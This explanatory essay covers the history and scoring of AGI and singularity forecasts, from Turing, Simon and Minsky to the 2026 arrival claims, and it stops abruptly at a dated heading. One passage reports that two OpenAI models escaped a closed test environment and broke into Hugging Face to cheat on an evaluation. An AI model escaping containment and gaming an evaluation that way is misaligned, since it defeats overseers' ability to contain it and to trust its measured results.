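# Forecasts of AGI and the Singularity: Their Record, Their Psychology, and Earlier Predictions About Technology

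## What do forecasts of AGI and a singularity predict, and how can they be scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes so fast, or those developing it become so intelligent, that human affairs cannot continue in their present form. Since 1950, scientists, futurists, company heads and survey panels have predicted dates for one or the other, and officials, investors and AI laboratories now plan with those dates in mind. Some of the dates have passed. Whether a forecast came true depends on what its author meant by the terms, and on whether the author gave a date, a probability or only a general expectation.

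### What the forecasts refer to

AGI has no agreed definition beyond the rough one above. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, a system must be capable across different kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing every action. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzle tests for AI, instead defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

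Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect further definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. One compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability and gives the result as a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Another, "transformative AI", is defined by its effects on society rather than its abilities, and those effects must be as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

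AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could fully take over every occupation. The two sound nearly alike, yet in the group's 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the label HLMI for a lower bar, machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The RAND review at one point attaches that weaker wording to the AI Impacts result. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its authors then checked it.)

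Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and how soon it would follow AGI is a separate forecast. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a fast route, which he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Bostrom later classed the passage from human level to superintelligence as slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that shortages of hardware, data or theory would delay superintelligence for a decade or more, even after machines could do all AI research. A person who expects AGI in 2030 can therefore expect superintelligence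 in 2030, in 2045 or never, without contradiction.

"Singularity" is the most loosely defined of these terms. Fisher and Severini (2025) report at least nine overlapping theories of it in *Making AI Inevitable*. One meaning, which goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, is that technology keeps accelerating until life cannot go on as before. Other writers mean Good's intelligence explosion, or an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict what will happen. The futurist Ray Kurzweil adds a merger of people with machines.

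These senses call for different evidence. Accelerating change should appear in long series of technical or economic data. An intelligence explosion should appear as AI systems building better successors with less and less human help. A limit of prediction is hard to test because the claim is about what people will fail to foresee. The dates also differ, with Kurzweil putting human-level AI at around 2029 and the merger at around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

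People who define AGI the same way may still be predicting different stages of its development and use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it later has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

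### Dates, probabilities and conditions

Many well-known forecasts consist of a single date. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025 (Electrek, 2026). Anyone can see when such a date has passed, but no one can tell from the date alone how sure the forecaster was.

Forecasters can supply the missing confidence by giving a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year, such as "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030". The survey date of 2047 for HLMI is a forecast of this kind, since the researchers' pooled answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Neither HLMI's arrival in 2040 nor its absence in 2050 would refute that forecast.

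A full distribution spreads probability over all possible years and "never". In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra produced one by estimating when the available computing power would match benchmarks drawn from biology, such as the computing capacity of the brain. Her median was around 2050, but reporting only that year omits most of the forecast, including the substantial probability she put on the 2030s and 2040s.

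A conditional forecast applies only if some condition is met. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and technical scaling, and that a long stagnation, or AI winter, would substantially change the outlook. If the condition fails, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. The forecaster therefore has to state the condition in advance, so that "it would have happened if the funding had continued" can't be introduced after the deadline as an excuse.

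### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a forecaster could reach it by quoting the long-run average every morning. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards confidence when it proves right. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

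Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

Suppose two forecasters gave probabilities of 90% and 30% to "AGI by the end of 2025". A third, who had no idea, said 50%.

| Stated probability | Score if the answer is "yes" | Score if the answer is "no" |
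|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

On the usual view that 2025 ended without AGI, the "no" column applies and the 30% forecaster did best. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes disproportionately, so the 90% forecaster, who gave three times the probability, takes nine times the penalty.

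The rule also rewards honesty, because a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she reports the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 90% to attract attention, it is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If she says 0% to look tough-minded, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30.

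One question is poor evidence of a forecaster's skill. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten events should see about one of them fail to happen, which gives an average score of (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09. If only three of the ten happen, the average rises to 0.57. The failed forecast for 2025 could belong to either record, and we would need the results of the other nine questions to tell which.

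### Why AGI forecasts resist scoring

There is no such run of questions for AGI. Sarma and colleagues call it a one-time event, on which nobody has a track record. Splitting it by year ("by 2025", "by 2026", "by 2027") produces more questions but no independent trials, because a forecaster who misjudges the underlying progress will miss all of them together. People can build a record on nearer questions, such as whether a system will pass 90% on a certain exam by a certain year, but success on those does not guarantee success in forecasting a vague event decades away. Nobody knows whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who are selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

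Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has to replace vague definitions with concrete criteria that will settle each question. Sarma and colleagues observe that this narrows what is being predicted and makes it easier to achieve, so the dates on such platforms are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Other forecasts have no deadline. In a June 2025 essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence". "Close" sets no date by which the claim could be proved wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also predicted in the essay that robots doing physical tasks would be commonplace by 2027. That prediction has a date, but readers could still disagree about what counts as "commonplace".

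The surviving record is also skewed toward failures, especially famous ones. Most past predictions about AI were informal, and nobody tracked them systematically. Electrek lists Musk's missed dates, including one he moved from 2025 to 2026 after 2025 had passed, and judges that he has been wrong every time. Every entry in such a list may be accurate, but calculating an error rate requires the total number of forecasts, including the dull ones. These collections also rarely include a researcher who said "not for fifty years" in an interview and gave far too late a date, because that kind of error doesn't make headlines.

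### The 2026 dispute over arrival

During 2026 several leaders of the AI industry announced that the singularity or AGI had arrived, while others with much the same public evidence denied it. Musk said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" and, according to LaPresse (2026), compared it to an event horizon and a point of no return. Altman said in a podcast on 25 July that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but Altman said that no single moment marked the tipping point.

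Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included this attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, did not think the attack showed that a singularity had begun. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that loss of control would be one part of a singularity, but that an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models were still pursuing a task that people had assigned, and the company was able to shut them down.

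In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered each sense of "singularity" separately. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, that nobody has merged with a machine, and that the future has not become unforeseeable. For Good's sense, he used ten tasks from an earlier bet, meant for an AI at least as good as the best human, and counted no more than two that current systems could do. The off switch is a good argument against the claim that AI is "beyond human control", but it doesn't address self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that models had begun to automate research, while people still chose the research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had spoken of "the foothills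 of the singularity", a phrase that even Marcus thought safer.

The dispute turned to AGI on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus made the same complaint in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and said that Astra fell short of AGI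 by conventional definitions.

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when only the notes it chose to write carried over between moves, and 99.9% when its hidden reasoning carried over too. In a run with both, it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, so its forecast was too slow. It still wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI, so it cannot fairly be accused of changing its standard afterwards.

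OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, which calls for different evidence. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of automating multi-step workflows. Such scores cannot show whether a system meets the charter's definition without human workers' scores for comparison.

The choice of judge can reverse the forecasters' ranking. Suppose the two forecasters from the table had assigned probabilities of 90% and 30% to "AGI by the end of September 2026". With Brockman as judge, the bold forecaster scores 0.01 and the cautious one 0.49. If Marcus judges the same machine, the scores are 0.81 and 0.09, and the cautious forecaster ranks first.

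Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, defined AGI before judging whether a model had reached it. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked whether Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from Anthropic, was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He answered "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He acknowledged that his definition left out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs.

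On 22 November Musk went further and announced that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, this came two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that the researcher and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Musk's post named no model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. If superintelligence means exceeding people in virtually all domains, a single proof is too little evidence for it, even if the proof is sound. LeCun's example is relevant under that definition but not under Mollick's, which covers only work at a computer.

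## What did the founders of AI predict?

The founders of AI research were often more specific than the executives who announced AGI in 2026. Between 1950 and 1970, they predicted particular feats and gave dates for them. Most of those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing was a British mathematician who helped found computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers have mostly used a simpler version, now called the Turing test, in which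 the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

Turing expected that around 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game well. By this he meant that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly. He was right about the hardware, since a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, and many home computers had about that much working memory in 2000. But no program of that time could pass as human through five minutes of free questioning.

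In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The 2025 experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, are much better evidence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* describes their trials with 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment service. Each interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which they believed was human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

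Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With that instruction, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without it, the rates were 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that played without a persona, was chosen in 21% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, in 23%.

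GPT-4.5 and Llama therefore exceeded Turing's 30% even without a persona. If we take 2025 as the date, his forecast took 75 years to come true instead of 50. The 30% mark is also low, since ELIZA came within seven points of it. His forecast of the program's size was less accurate. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he specified.

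Turing also made a forecast for a harder version of the game, with no questions barred. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine would stand a chance at it, and Turing said it would take at least 100 years. The 2025 experiments do not settle that forecast because their interrogators relied heavily on small talk, and nobody can score it as too early or too late before 2052.

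Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted, which they still can't. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy, to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent behaviour in computers seriously.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on what they called "artificial intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the conjecture behind the proposal, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

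The four men claimed less than the promise to solve AI in one summer that people sometimes attribute to them. Their conjecture has no date and is about what is possible in principle. They also believed that ten scientists working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language, the formation of concepts and self-improvement. The 1956 workshop produced no such advance. Its most impressive exhibit was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in formal logic, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had been developing before the workshop.

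At a conference fifty years later, McCarthy blamed the workshop's disappointing results on the fact that "AI is harder than we thought", according to Luke Muehlhauser's (2016) review of early AI forecasts for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

The best-known early forecasts come from a banquet speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) wrote the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, together. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces long passages from it, including the predictions, which were all for the next ten years.

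Simon said that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. That was 39.5 years after the speech, about four times as long as Simon had allowed. Deep Blue did not receive the title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers. At least one listener who knew chess well thought the forecast absurd. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, this listener recalls laughing because he had read about the chess program Simon was relying on.

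A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. William McCune's program EQP came closer in 1996, when it proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The prediction therefore took 39 years to come true, if proving a theorem that a person had proposed counts as "discovering" it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 would be important enough if it is sound, but a human researcher shares the credit for it too.

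Simon predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value". This is hard to grade, since critics disagree and Simon did not say how many had to be convinced. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already writing music in 1957, and he told his audience that a competent judge had found it "aesthetically interesting", so he was predicting only a moderate improvement on something he believed had already happened. The prediction still took longer than ten years to come true. A reasonable date is the 1990s, when David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the style of Bach that a concert audience mistook for Bach's own.

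The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", in the full wording given by Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Some retellings leave out everything after "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost trivial, because most psychological theories already consisted of such statements. The full prediction failed. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, and Simon and Newell had much to do with that, but most did not write their theories as programs by 1967 or afterwards.

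Simon added that "in a visible future" computers would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This was the closest he came in the speech to predicting AGI, but he gave no date by which it should happen.

### Simon and Minsky in the 1960s

A few years later, Simon did give a date, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote this from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and in both years machines were still far from having this ability.

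Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon named work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and services that people provide face to face, and he was right that these would be hard to automate. But people can keep a comparative advantage even if machines can do everything. An executive who types faster than her assistant may still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his claim about what machines would be able to do. His forecast still falls short of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, since he did not expect machines to do every task more cheaply than people.

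Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more cautious in 1961. He said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. He was more confident in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, but no program of the time could understand a children's story or recognise ordinary objects reliably, so the forecast failed.

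An even bolder forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of that it would teach itself to genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this too optimistic and said they would need 15 years.

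Minsky wrote a rebuttal soon after the article appeared and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach. The article is about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Darrach misspelled its name throughout. He also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The quoted timetable is also far shorter than the "generation" Minsky had given in his own book three years earlier.

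This doesn't prove that Darrach invented the line. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The 1967 book is better evidence of what Minsky believed than the *Life* quotation, which should not count as his forecast without a note that he disputed it.

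### Were the founders typical?

The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

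Michie published the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom turned it into a table and labeled the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

| Years until human-level AI | Answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

Other accounts differ by a person or two. Muehlhauser gives shares of 27%, 32% and 42% for the last three groups, and Katja Grace counts 63 respondents in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015).

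The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. The 18 people who said twenty years or less were wrong, and on the usual view so were the 19 who said fifty. The largest group expected it to take more than fifty years, and they have not been wrong so far. Grace points out that the median wait was longer than in almost all of the surveys taken over the next four decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, for instance, the median date for their version of HLMI was 2040, less than thirty years away. The answers offered in 1972 were widely spaced, though, so someone who expected it in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

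The poll is limited evidence of what researchers thought in the 1950s, because its respondents had since seen sixteen years of slow progress after Dartmouth. In 1957, some of them may have been as hopeful as Simon. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a separate survey of experts, also described machines as "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

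Muehlhauser had to rely on books, speeches and interviews for the earlier years. He concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. Most early papers don't forecast human-level AI, and he suggests that sceptics had less reason to write a forecast down. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders.

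Some prominent people were cautious from the beginning. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of the early research, reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military value before 1980. He added that people and computers might think in partnership for "10 or 500" years. When McCarthy and Minsky argued their case at a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

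But several leaders of the field were optimists. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. I. J. Good also made early forecasts that machines would surpass people. Newspapers and funders were more likely to hear these men's opinions than those of Michie's anonymous respondents.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

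The most thorough early criticism came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He observed that researchers in game playing, translation and pattern recognition had all succeeded quickly on easy cases and then met unexpected difficulty. He compared those who expected more of the same methods to work to alchemists, whose early results encouraged them to believe they could turn lead into gold.

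Dreyfus argued that people do not think by working through explicit rules. A chess player first notices that one area of the board looks promising, which he called "zeroing in", and only then calculates moves, which he called "counting out". He thought a computer could only count out, and that there were too many possibilities for that to produce good chess. He mentioned that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. He was describing the chess programs of the time, but his opponents turned this into a claim that no computer would ever beat a child, and they were delighted when Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat Dreyfus himself in 1967.

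Dreyfus was still wrong about what counting out could achieve. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and played at world-champion level without anything like a human sense of where to look. Muehlhauser defends some of Dreyfus's sweeping remarks about what a "digital computer" cannot do by arguing that he meant computers programmed by the methods of his day. That defense doesn't work for chess, because Deep Blue relied on a much faster version of those methods.

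Dreyfus's criticism was more accurate outside chess. Programs built from hand-written rules made poor progress with ordinary language, vision and common sense for decades, and the systems that later did better learned from examples. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus misinformed, but after reading the paper he judged him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube made a weaker argument in 1961. He claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence, but he did not explain why it would not also rule out intelligence in a brain.

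Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, he wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. He approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the general work on robots that was supposed to connect them. In a televised debate with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, he argued that a general-purpose robot was not a realistic goal. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

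Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion and about robots, which remained confined to narrow jobs for decades. He also expected useful results to come from separate, specialised projects. They did until recently, but a single general method now produces language models that translate, write programs and hold conversations.

### Why the forecasts were too early

The founders had seen real and surprising successes. Simon told his audience about programs that proved theorems, played a fair game of checkers, learned to tell the letter A from O and designed electric motors. He warned that the examples were "still very few", but he based his predictions for the next ten years on how quickly they had appeared. *Allen Newell*, from the memoir *This Could Be Important*, describes how the first programs seemed to confirm the old belief that reasoning is the highest part of human intelligence.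 Many early researchers thought the same principles would explain both good chess and intelligence in general. Muehlhauser quotes the obvious objection from a later history, that brilliant chess players are often unexceptional at other things.

A small success on a problem was also a poor guide to how much work remained. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. To look two moves ahead, one for each side, a program has to consider 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences. For four moves it is about 1.5 million, and for six about 1.8 billion. Good programs can discard many of these, but each extra move still multiplies the work. A method that easily solves a simplified puzzle can therefore become useless on a slightly larger one.

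Researchers also misjudged how much computing power they would need. At the 1961 panel, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas", but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

The most serious mistake was about which tasks are hard. Michie explained it in 1973. Amateurs can see that a grandmaster's chess is deep because they find chess difficult themselves. But Michie wrote that "every man is a Grandmaster" at walking through a room or fitting two parts together, after a lifetime of practice he doesn't notice, so he assumes these tasks are simple. Michie contrasted the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back. Engineers could describe the spacecraft's surroundings with a few equations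 and prepare a routine for every likely event. They couldn't do the same for the trip to the shop, where the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the pavement wet.

Common sense is difficult for a similar reason. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote programs that understood simple English. When city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Change the ending to "because they advocated revolution", and "they" means the women. Readers understand this without effort, using knowledge of politics that no programmer had thought to write down.

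The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts how, after the first successes, Newell concentrated on what kept the programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on this in his last book, in 1990. Michie was more hopeful. In the 1973 article he listed seven abilities that a complete system would need, including planning, recovery from errors and learning from experience. Experimental programs already had each of them separately, and he judged that a primitive system with all seven was "not very far off". But he thought the most important one, the ability to generalise from examples, was still the least understood.

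## Where did dates for a singularity come from?

The founders of AI predicted what machines would be able to do. Forecasts of a break in human history came separately, from long trends in energy use, population and, later, computing power. Forecasters extended a trend forward and looked for the year in which it could not continue.

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power people obtained from the world's coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he checked the rate against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamship, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American who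 lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

His figures do not support the word "unlimited". Ten doublings in a century would multiply power by 1,024, which is large but finite. The estimate was also much too high, since the world's energy use grew only about tenfold in the twentieth century.

Adams gave dates for a limit in a later essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, finished on 1 January 1909. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase, which he associated with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300 years, which he rounded to 17.5, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years (√17.5)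 would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected this limit by or before 2025, but 2025 was his fallback date. He got it by supposing that the Mechanical Phase would last a hundred years longer, for 400 years in total. The next two phases would then take √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and end in about 2025.

The rule is mathematically flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a calculation in months ends the Electric Phase in 1905 instead of 1917. The series also never ends, because repeated square roots approach one instead of zero. If we continue it in years, the phases shrink toward one year each. Adams got a final date only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase.

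Adams may not have meant the date very seriously. He wrote that finding the right formula was a job for physicists, and he allowed for either a long standstill or human control of cosmic forces. Burich (1987) argues that Adams loved paradox and that historians have misinterpreted his mixing of science and history.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race".

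Ulam did not say when the conversation took place or when the singularity might come. He was summarising and used no quotation marks, so the phrase may be Ulam's, though later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of superhuman minds.

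Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and he was wrong.

### How growth can reach infinity

A forecaster can get a date for a singularity from a trend only if the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth never does. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, but its size is still finite in every future year.

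Hyperbolic growth is different because the growth rate itself rises with size. In its simplest form,

dN/dt = kN²

Here N is the size of the population, t is time and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by N shows that the growth rate is kN, so a population that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. To solve the equation, we divide by N² and integrate:

1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

N₀ is the starting population. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1/(kN₀). As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without limit.

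Suppose a population of 1 billion is initially growing by 1% a year. Then kN₀ = 0.01, and the population becomes infinite after 100 years. It reaches 2 billion after 50 years, 4 billion after 75 and 8 billion after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into the 100 years. At a constant 1% a year, the same population would reach only 2.7 billion in that time.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

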